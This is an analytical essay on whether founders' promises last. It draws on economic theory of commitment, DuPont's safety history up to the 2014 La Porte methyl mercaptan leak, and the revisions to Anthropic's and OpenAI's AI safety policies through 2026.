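Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but limited extra weight on inflation. One who cares only about inflation will let employment swing too much after a large shock, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil. A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, argued that in some conditions society can avoid this problem by giving an ordinary central banker a well-chosen target. Likewise, if a firm can write precise instructions, it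 might do better to give them to a sensible officer than to appoint a zealot.

### When breaking the promise is right

Large shocks are a problem for any promise, because the person who made it did not know everything. Suppose some of Birch's locks jam in fires, and a safety laboratory offers to pay for the entry records to find out which ones. The founder's promise never to sell records was meant to protect customers, but refusing the laboratory could kill some of them. A leader who kept the pledge in this case would defeat its purpose.

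Strotz thought people don't commit themselves in advance more often because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. They are so uncertain that they will even pay to keep their options open. The argument applies more strongly to a company, because its founder may be trying to bind strangers fifty years later.

Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that a policy rule matters because it changes what other people do beforehand. Until then, as Fischer (1988) explains, a rule for monetary policy seemed to add nothing, because officials with full discretion could simply choose any policy that was good. Likewise, Birch might behave perfectly with an honest leader and no pledge, but hospitals would have less reason to install its locks.

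Whether a strict or a flexible pledge is better depends mostly on how likely each is to lead to a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a strict pledge will one day prevent something like the fire research and do $300 million of harm, an expected cost of $30 million. Suppose also that if leaders could set the pledge aside, there is a 50 percent chance that one would do so for bad reasons and cost customers $100 million, an expected cost of $50 million. The strict pledge is then better, but if the chance of a real emergency is 20 percent, its expected cost is $60 million and the flexible pledge is better. These figures are invented, and a real founder would have to guess them, but the comparison suggests that strict pledges suit subjects where the facts change slowly and the temptation is strong.

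If a promise has an exception for emergencies, someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. A chief executive facing bankruptcy may sincerely think that a large offer for the records qualifies. The exception is much safer if the decision belongs to someone who gains nothing from it.

### How an outsider could tell learning from temptation

A company that drops a pledge will nearly always say it has learned something, and its leader may believe this. Outsiders can check several things, though they cannot know what the leader believes.

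The best evidence is a written statement from before the temptation arose. If Birch's founder wrote that the firm should reconsider the pledge if the records were ever needed to prevent deaths, that would clearly cover the fire research but not a broker's offer. Without such a statement, an outsider can at least ask whether the new facts bear on the original reason for the pledge.

Timing can also help show whether a leader learned something new or gave in to temptation. If governments had nationalized oil fields because they had learned to run them better, the oil price should not have made much difference. When firms in an industry drop a restraint just after it starts to cost them more money, temptation is the more likely explanation. But a competitor's arrival can make a restraint cost more and also reduce the good it does. If every other lock maker sells its customers' records, Birch's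 refusal protects fewer people. That would be a relevant discovery if the founder had wanted to prevent a trade in such records, but a poor excuse if she had thought that customers' records were not hers to sell.

It also matters whom the change harms. Kydland and Prescott's patent example suggests a test, since a government can shorten patents on future inventions without taking anything from people who have already invented something. Birch could likewise apply a new policy only to customers who buy after the announcement. A firm that has honestly changed its mind can usually accept that limit, but one that needs the money now will want the old records.

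A leader's willingness to wait is informative for a similar reason. Strotz was willing to trust people's judgment about a period starting a couple of years ahead, and worried mainly about decisions that bring an immediate benefit and later harm. If Birch's chief executive still supports the change even though it can take effect only after her bonus is settled, her reasons are probably better than they would otherwise appear. This test is unfair in a real emergency, when waiting does harm.

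Over a longer period, an outsider can see whether a firm's changes tend to tighten or loosen its pledges. Honest revisions should sometimes tighten a pledge, because new information should sometimes show that it was too weak. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, five revisions in a row would loosen the pledge only about 3 percent of the time. A run of loosening is not proof of bad faith, because some firms deliberately start with very cautious rules. But such a firm could have said at the start that it expected to relax them.

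Learning and temptation will often occur together, and then the size of the change to the pledge matters more than the motive. The fire laboratory needs to know which doors jammed and when, but not anyone's name. The fire risk explains what Birch did if it shares only that information and keeps the rest of the pledge, but explains only part of it if Birch also sells the full records to the data broker.

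## What does DuPont's safety record from 1802 to 2014 show?

People usually weaken a safety rule through small savings, such as putting off a repair or skipping a written procedure so that a plant can restart. Large temptations like the data broker's offer for Birch's records are rare. The chemical company DuPont is a good test because it did dangerous work for two centuries and called safety a core value.

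DuPont's history involves both personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, and process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions in hazardous plants. A company can be good at one and bad at the other without noticing, because minor injuries happen often enough to measure, but a badly run plant may go years without a disaster.

### The powder mills on the Brandywine

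Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, a French immigrant who had trained under the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, began building gunpowder mills beside the Brandywine River in Delaware in 1802. *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont*, by DuPont employee James Klein, quotes du Pont's plans, which dealt mostly with what we would now call process safety. He wanted the buildings at "prudent distances from each other". Each mill had thick granite walls on three sides, with a light roof and a weaker side facing the river, so that an explosion would blow out over the water and away from the workers.

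The plans also placed the director's house where he could see the whole plant from its windows. Du Pont and his wife Sophie raised seven children there, so his family shared some of the danger. Burdick reports in *Gunpowder Industry* that an explosion injured Sophie in 1818 and that their son Alexis died fighting a fire at the mill in 1857.

The mills also had strict rules for individual workers. An 1811 notice banned "all kind of play or disorderly fun", and the powdermen wore boots held together with wooden pegs because metal could strike a spark.

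Some evidence about the early mills comes from documents of the time. Payroll ledgers in Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts* record pension payments to Nancy Dougherty, whose husband died in an explosion in 1815. In an 1843 letter in Hagley's *Powder Workers, 1820-1860*, the founder's son Alfred Victor wrote that he and his brothers spent hours in the mills every day. He also wrote that since 1802 new men had been required to work outdoors for a considerable time before entering a mill, and that the firm had never hired anyone who had worked in another powder mill. Alfred Victor was a small child in 1802, so he must have learned from others that the rules began then.

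The evidence is weaker for the rule that best fits the company's image, which barred employees from a new or rebuilt mill until "a member of top management" had personally operated it. Klein quotes the rule from a notice signed by E. I. du Pont but gives no date, and "top management" sounds more like the twentieth century than the early nineteenth. The notice may be a later paraphrase of a real rule.

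Accounts of the 1818 explosion also differ, with Klein giving 34 deaths and Burdick 36. Burdick says people blamed the explosion on a foreman's drinking, and the company then banned alcohol from the site. Klein quotes a company letter from two years later, which says the firm had rebuilt all the mills to a safer plan, so that when another mill blew up, nobody was hurt and the neighbouring mills didn't explode.

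The same disaster, in 1818, led the firm to break its ban on hiring from other powder mills, the only exception Alfred Victor knew of. Only three of the firm's men still dared to start the remaining mills. The ban may have been meant to keep out bad habits or protect trade secrets, but the family set it aside when keeping it would have stopped production.

About 100 people died in explosions at the mills between 1805 and 1860. *The Powdermen*, a museum marker in the Historical Marker Database, gives 228 deaths over the site's 120 years, which leaves about 128 after 1860, so deaths per year rose slightly. But Hagley Museum and Library's *Points of Interest* shows that the workforce grew from 120 in 1820 to 345 in 1860, so the risk to each worker probably fell.

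### How supervision became rules and statistics

By 1902 DuPont had forty plants, and no family could spend hours a day in each. Managers began to replace personal supervision with offices and rules. At a corporate meeting in 1911, someone ranked safety first, quality second and cost last. Later that year the company set up Safety Commissions, which wrote operating rules, standard drawings and injury report forms. In 1915 it added a Safety Division to inspect plants and review new designs.

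The explosives department was meanwhile trying to make its workers more efficient. In 1911 it adopted the methods of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who timed workers' tasks and paid bonuses to those who finished quickly. Rumm explains in *Scientific Management and Industrial Engineering at Du Pont* that the department could not use speed bonuses because a worker in a hurry might cause an explosion. In September 1913 it tried out a new kind of foreman at its Repauno dynamite works. A day later an explosion killed the foreman and three other workers. After another fatal explosion in December, rumours spread that foremen had been rushing the men, and managers suspended the experiments.

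DuPont put safety ahead of efficiency here, but it gave up very little, since the efficiency programme had saved an estimated $6,500 in 1912 and the two explosions cost more than $34,000. *The Du Pont Experiments in Scientific Management* (Stabile, 1987) argues that the allegations led the company to approach safety more systematically. The Safety Commissions already existed by then, so the explosions probably sped up a change already under way.

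DuPont did not apply its objection to speed bonuses in its new businesses, which included rayon, cellophane and other chemical products. By 1938, at least thirty plants paid bonuses tied to output, covering 27 percent of the company's hourly workers. Managers had rejected such bonuses because of the danger of explosions, and may have seen no reason to reject them in the new businesses.

Klein reports that deaths at DuPont fell from 5.66 per million hours worked in 1910 to 0.09 in 1931. For people working 2,500 hours a year, that means about one death a year per 70 workers in 1910 and one per 4,400 in 1931. Some of the improvement presumably came from the move into less explosive products. The company also made plant managers, rather than safety specialists, responsible for preventing accidents, and offered training to every worker. Lewis DeBlois, the first head of the Safety Division, wrote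 a book that treated safety as the responsibility of management rather than workers, according to a poster from TU Delft.

Klein dates DuPont's modern process safety programme to a 1965 accident in Louisville, Kentucky, that killed 12 people. Headquarters then asked every site to look for possible catastrophes, and in 1979 it issued a company-wide guideline on hazardous processes. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed about 2,000 people. DuPont used the same chemical to make an insecticide, and it quickly developed a process that made the chemical inside the reactor and used it up at once. Nobody had to ship or store it any more, so the change, like the founder's walls, protected people even if someone made a mistake.

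### Selling safety to other companies

Other companies wanted to learn DuPont's methods, and in 1968 DuPont set up a business to sell them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) describes what the business sold. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone.

In the 1990s, a DuPont team compared sites with many injuries to sites with few. From this it drew the Bradley Curve, a graph that links a stronger safety culture to fewer injuries. DuPont later added a survey of 24 multiple-choice questions to measure safety culture. The survey covered 12 of the 22 elements of DuPont's own safety system and left out those most relevant to process safety, such as how a plant controls changes to its equipment.

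In 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety. In response, DuPont's consultants wrote 13 process safety questions that clients could add to the survey. But DuPont's headquarters left the questions out when it surveyed its own plants. In 2012 the plant at La Porte, Texas, placed in the survey's top category, "World Class".

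### Belle, Buffalo and La Porte

By then two DuPont workplaces had already had fatal accidents. At Belle, West Virginia, three incidents occurred within 33 hours in January 2010. In one of them, a hose burst and sprayed a worker with phosgene, a toxic gas, which killed him. That November an explosion at a plant in Buffalo, New York, killed a welder working on top of a tank. After Belle, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that DuPont clarify its rules for reviewing changes to a plant before making them. The Board closed that recommendation in April 2013.

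The accident at La Porte began with a design fault. The plant made an insecticide from methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical that smells of rotten cabbage. In 2011 DuPont spent about $20 million on a project to cut emissions and raise production, centred on a new incinerator for waste gas. The pipe to the incinerator had low points where liquid collected, which raised the pressure in other equipment. Managers told operators to drain the liquid inside the manufacturing building, and from January 2014 they had to do this once every shift. Nobody analysed the liquid, although workers reported that it smelled strongly of sulphur.

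On Monday, November 10, 2014, water diluted one of the raw materials and forced the unit to shut down. An automatic safety device should have prevented this, but workers had bypassed it during maintenance that spring and never reconnected it. During the shutdown, water also got into the methyl mercaptan feed pipe. In the cold weather, the two liquids formed an ice-like solid called a hydrate, which blocked the pipe.

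Engineers worked out the likely cause on Friday morning and asked operators to melt the blockage by running hot water over the outside of the pipe. Methyl mercaptan expands when heated, so operators opened valves into the waste gas pipe to relieve the pressure. This connected the liquid chemical to a pipe that was meant only for gas and had drain valves inside the building. Nobody carried out a hazard analysis, reviewed the change or wrote a procedure. The only written message to the night shift supervisor was a log entry about unplugging the pipe.

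The blockage cleared early on Saturday, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas pipe. Pressure alarms sounded at 2:51 am. The night shift assumed the usual liquid had built up again, and the supervisor and an operator went separately to the building, probably to drain it. Someone, most likely the supervisor, opened the drain valves on the third floor shortly after 3 am. The chemical poured out and turned to vapour, killing him. The operator radioed for help at about 3:30 and also died.

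Three operators who did not know about the leak ran in to help without breathing equipment. One died and the other two got out. The dead man's brother, who worked in the control room, took three emergency respirators into the building, although colleagues warned him not to go. He gave one to a survivor on the stairs and tried to put another on his brother, but died before he could connect his own mask to an air tank. Nearly 24,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan escaped.

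The building's gas detectors triggered an alarm only in the control room, and only at 25 parts per million, although the legal limit for workers was 10. The alarm had gone off 32 times in the previous 17 hours. Operators attributed the alarms to the work on the blocked pipe, and they had long been used to the smell.

### The improvements DuPont put off

In *CSB Releases Final Report into Fatal 2014 Incident at DuPont La Porte* (2019), the Chemical Safety Board's interim head said DuPont had put off improvements that could have prevented the fatal release. People at the company had identified most of the problems beforehand.

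| Problem | When people identified it | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had shown that the building's ventilation worked | A 2009 audit | Marked the problem as solved in 2010 after scheduling tests, started testing two years late and never measured the side where the leak happened |
| A hydrate could block the feed pipe | A 2011 hazard analysis | Gave it the lowest risk rating and added neither pipe heating nor a safe way to clear it |
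| Liquid collected in the waste gas pipe | After the new incinerator started in 2011 | Had operators drain it by hand, and was still working on a replacement in late 2014 |
| Both rooftop fans were out of order | June and October 2014 | Wrote an "urgent" repair order for the second fan, but neither was working on November 15 |

Some of these failures mattered more than others. The Board thought working fans would probably not have saved anyone, because so much gas escaped. Heating the feed pipe, however, would have prevented the blockage.

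The Board found that flawed engineering design and the lack of adequate safeguards caused the release. It also found that poor follow-up of audits, unreviewed changes to equipment, a disorganized emergency response and other weaknesses in process safety management made the accident worse. It attributed those weaknesses to a plant culture that did not support strong process safety.

DuPont's corporate standard recommended that sites assess their process safety culture, but La Porte never formally did. This looks like decoupling, since the plant had extensive written policies that it often did not follow in its daily work. The Board thought an assessment would probably have made the plant more aware of its problems. That may be optimistic, because employees had already described some of these problems. In comments on the 2012 survey, one wrote that "real" process safety had suffered and that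 the plant's processes might have become less safe. Another thought the plant's passion for safety had slipped over ten years. The plant did nothing with these comments, so it might also have ignored the results of a formal assessment. The comments were mixed, however, and one supervisor wrote that managers put production far below safety.

### Did the founder's imprint decay?

DuPont's record does not show the steady decline in safety we might expect if its founding imprint had simply decayed. A supervisor at La Porte did describe a "long slow slide" four months before the accident there. But the earlier Louisville accident killed three times as many people, and DuPont wrote its main process safety guidelines after Louisville. No measure of the company's process safety covers the whole period from 1802 to 2014, so the slide may have started from a lower point than people remembered.

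The imprint may instead have survived as personal safety while process safety weakened. The survey and the plant's bonus plan fit this reading. In 2014 the plan paid La Porte workers for results such as beating production targets and cutting costs, and took 5 percent off the group's bonus for each recorded injury, up to 50 percent. A chemical leak that injured nobody did not count as a safety failure under the plan. A century earlier, DuPont's explosives managers had refused to pay workers for speed.

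Even the evidence on personal safety is doubtful. The supervisor who spoke of a slide also said that staff worked to keep the number of incidents down and didn't need "to report every detail". Workers who reported an injury cost their colleagues money, so a low count might reflect unreported injuries as well as safe work.

This reading also gets the order of events partly wrong. E. I. du Pont's most distinctive measures, the spacing and the granite walls, were for process safety. Injury statistics came a century later, when managers needed a way to compare many plants. The practice that lasted best may therefore be counting injuries, which DuPont adopted between 1911 and 1931, rather than anything imprinted by the founder. The company could put injury counting into a report or sell it to a client more easily than it could the founder's caution about where to place a building.

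Forgetting explains less here than in the cases Trevor Kletz collected. The plant's technical documents described the hydrate, and its engineers identified it within days. They knew how to melt it, but nobody had worked out a safe way to do it.

### Costs, local managers and the end of family control

The unit was under pressure to produce more. DuPont could sell all the insecticide it made, and in 2014 La Porte hired a consultant to raise the unit's output. But the Board's report does not describe a manager refusing to pay for a repair. Some failures, such as giving the blockage the lowest risk rating, look more like poor judgment than attempts to save money. Cost pressure may have worked less directly, by making a quick restart seem more urgent than a written procedure.

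Local managers were responsible for many of the failures. Corporate rules required a review before anyone changed the piping, and La Porte did not do one. Its staff also marked audit findings as solved when they had only planned a fix. Headquarters shares the blame, because it chose the survey questions and its system did not catch the plant's weaknesses. The deaths at Belle and Buffalo make it harder to treat La Porte as an exception.

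The end of family leadership does not explain the timing well. Lammot du Pont Copeland, a descendant of the founder, was president when the Louisville plant exploded in 1965. The family gave up the top posts within about six years of that accident, before the 1979 guideline and more than forty years before La Porte.

Growth probably mattered more than the family's departure. In 1843 the owners walked through the mills every day and would have smelled any leak themselves. Once DuPont had dozens of plants, its leaders depended on reports, so a du Pont in charge in 2014 would have read the same reports from La Porte describing a world-class plant.

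### How DuPont responded

In July 2015 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, proposed $273,000 in penalties and placed DuPont in a programme for severe violators (OSHA, 2015). The Texas Tribune reported that OSHA had already proposed a $99,000 fine over the insecticide unit and had then found violations elsewhere at the plant. OSHA's head, David Michaels, noted that DuPont marketed its safety expertise to other employers and called the four deaths evidence of "a failed safety program". DuPont said it was disappointed with OSHA's classification. In a statement quoted by EHS Today, it called safety a core value and pointed out that it had introduced its first safety rules in 1811.

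DuPont also reanalysed the insecticide unit's hazards with a better method, and employees told the Board that this produced hundreds of action items nobody had identified in more than thirty years of such reviews. In 2015 the La Porte plant stopped cutting bonuses for injuries and tied the safety part of the bonus to training courses and medical examinations. This removed a reason to hide injuries, but the bonus still did not depend on process safety. From 2017, headquarters required every site to assess its process safety culture and added process safety questions to the survey.

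DuPont never reopened the insecticide unit. It announced in 2016 that market conditions had changed and that a restart would cost too much, and it dismantled the unit the next year. DuPont merged with Dow in August 2017, and by 2019 the combined company was preparing to sell the safety consulting business.

### What one company cannot prove

Chance could have contributed to the cluster of three fatal process accidents in five years. If a company DuPont's size normally had one such accident every five years, which is a guess, it would have three or more in a given five-year period about 8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one such cluster in two centuries is much higher.

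DuPont is also an unusual case, studied for its reputation for safety, and investigators described La Porte in detail because four people died there. Other plants may have had broken fans, unanswered audits and generous survey scores in 2014 without a fatal leak. To find out whether DuPont's founding made it safer than its competitors, or whether it had become less safe, researchers would have to compare overdue repairs and untested safeguards across many companies' plants, including those where nothing went wrong.

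## Have AI firms' safety promises lasted while their founders stayed in charge?

Founders still run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, so when either company drops a promise, we can't blame a successor. DuPont, by contrast, had changed leaders many times before the deaths at La Porte.

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic's founders withdrew a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind and refused to let the Pentagon use their model, Claude, for two purposes. They refused even though officials had threatened to punish them. Since the same people made both decisions at the same firm, its leadership, staff and founding history can't by themselves explain why one restraint ended and the other held.

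### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required the company to have matching safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later changelog entry restates this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

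According to Anthropic (2026), the policy pushed staff to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The company had also promised to pause if it couldn't meet its safeguard standards, but it had left the standards for the fourth level and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what more capable models would require.

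Anthropic's models soon approached the policy's harder levels. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it replaced the policy.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

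Anthropic still commits to delay development in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. In one, the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither condition would hold if Anthropic were level with one careless rival, so the policy would not require a delay in the situation where pausing would hurt the company most.

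The new version added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining why the benefits justify them. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, nearly three months early. However, the company had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it graded the result itself.

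### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

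The policy's main argument is that if a careful developer paused and its rivals didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this had not yet happened.

These reasons don't all support the same change. An unclear threshold is a reason to rewrite it, or to act cautiously when in doubt, as Anthropic said it had been doing. Only the arguments about rivals and about safeguards too hard to achieve alone explain why the company would drop an unconditional pledge to pause. Both arguments could be correct. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so the biggest change was probably in how soon keeping the pledge might hurt the company. Time inconsistency usually arises in this situation.

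In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out that the company's policy had always allowed for revision, and had specifically mentioned dropping key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", Strotz's image for precommitment, and he expected some of them to be upset.

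Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had ever required a pause. An engineer who joined the company because of the pledge, or a legislator who took it as a sign that companies could restrain themselves, lost what they had relied on. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the policy, so it didn't break the letter of it, but most people would have taken the policy as a firmer promise than that.

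The best defence of version 3.0 is that outsiders can learn more from it. Under the old rule, the company could decide that a model fell just short of a vague threshold and carry on. Now, if it relies on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must say so, compare its safeguards with theirs and get explicit approval from its board and from a trust that has a role in its governance. These requirements make a bad decision easier to criticize but don't prevent it, and the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a very powerful model and leaves out important information.

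### How the policy has changed since 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision. The table lists the changes that most clearly loosened or tightened the policy.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
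| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional pause | Risk Reports, Roadmaps and some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None, though it clarifies that the company may still choose to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Arguably, a higher threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | None |
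| 3.4, July 2026 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | The company must disclose when it removes material from public reports |

Anthropic's revisions have tightened some rules and loosened others, so the policy passes the test of whether a firm ever tightens its own rules. But most of the loosening since 2025 affects what Anthropic must do before building or releasing a model, while most of the tightening affects what it must disclose or let others review.

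Some of the looser rules may be improvements. Anthropic said that rushing to finish evaluations every three months made them worse, and it had missed that deadline by only three days. The change to the security standard is harder to judge. The company argued that insiders contributed little to the relevant risks, but it made the change in the month the standard first applied.

Version 3.4 also shows how hard it is to write a threshold for AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the overall rate of progress. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it. AI would be doing much more of the work, but Anthropic decided that this case should not meet the second condition, because overall progress would not be accelerating.

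On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

### A delay that no rule required

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. That September, its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on November 30 he announced the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. It might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

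*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also recently held back the general release of new models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making its successors more capable. He wanted legislation to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the offer. He supposed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the level he feared, and the waits would then total only 84 days. Lifland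 (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours that the company had found new ways to break encryption had spread over the weekend.

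In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Version 3.4 of the policy has a similar but weaker statement, that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its rules don't cover. The promise to pause was a published rule in 2023, but by late 2026 it depended mostly on a leader's word. The six-week delay is more than the old pledge ever produced, but a successor with different views could decide against the next delay without changing the policy.

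### Refusing the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its limits on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

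Amodei explained the reasons in emails to a senior official. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law didn't account for the surveillance AI made possible. The company also said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

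On February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

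At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The government used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to fight in two courts. In California, it won a preliminary order in March and a fuller judgment on August 27. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

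But Anthropic lost in Washington, DC, where a federal appeals court ruled two to one on September 25 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

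The refusal risked more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract of up to $200 million. The California order describes the government's actions as threatening to cripple the company. Anthropic survived well enough to go public nine months later, but its founders couldn't have known that in February. They may also have expected some benefits, since Amodei has written that many recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice it is known for. And they may have expected the government to compromise, since the two sides kept exchanging draft contract language until March 4. Even so, Anthropic kept the limits after the government punished it, which is the strongest evidence of a commitment in either company's record.

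The commitment was narrower than the public dispute might suggest. Anthropic had already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The two remaining limits were contract clauses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

### OpenAI's promises under Sam Altman

Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 when the board removed him. He was on the board when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. The Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project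 would succeed within two years. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. This is an unusual promise for a company, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety, when a favourable judgment would end its own chance of winning. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and the two companies have competed ever since. Nobody can show that OpenAI broke its promise, because outsiders can't establish that a rival met the conditions. OpenAI has changed its legal structure since 2018, but the pledge would be just as hard to enforce under any structure.

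OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is more like Anthropic's policy. OpenAI originally used it to rate models from low to critical on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could release a model only if the model's rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that rating was high or below.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. It reduced the levels to two, high and critical, and stopped tracking the risk that models might become dangerously persuasive, which it planned to handle through other policies. It also added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully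 increase the overall danger of severe harm.

Ten months later, Anthropic also made its pause depend on what rivals were doing. OpenAI keeps its rule unless a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic has a duty to delay only if its rivals are far behind or behaving well. So when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's rule still applies and Anthropic's mostly doesn't. But both companies' founders had concluded that they shouldn't promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did.

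### Why one restraint held and another didn't

| Restraint | How clear it was | What keeping it could cost | Who could see a breach | Did it depend on rivals? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Unclear at the higher levels | Its place among the leading developers | Mostly Anthropic, which assessed its own models | Not as written, but the founders came to think it should | Dropped in February 2026 |
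| Anthropic's ban on two military uses | Fairly clear | The Pentagon agreement and other government-related business | The Pentagon, and soon the public | No | Kept |
| OpenAI's pledge to assist a safer rival | Unclear | Its chance to build AGI first | Mostly OpenAI | Yes, entirely | Never used |
| OpenAI's rules on safeguards | Fairly clear in 2023 | Delayed or cancelled models | Mostly OpenAI | Since 2025, in part | Loosened in April 2025 |

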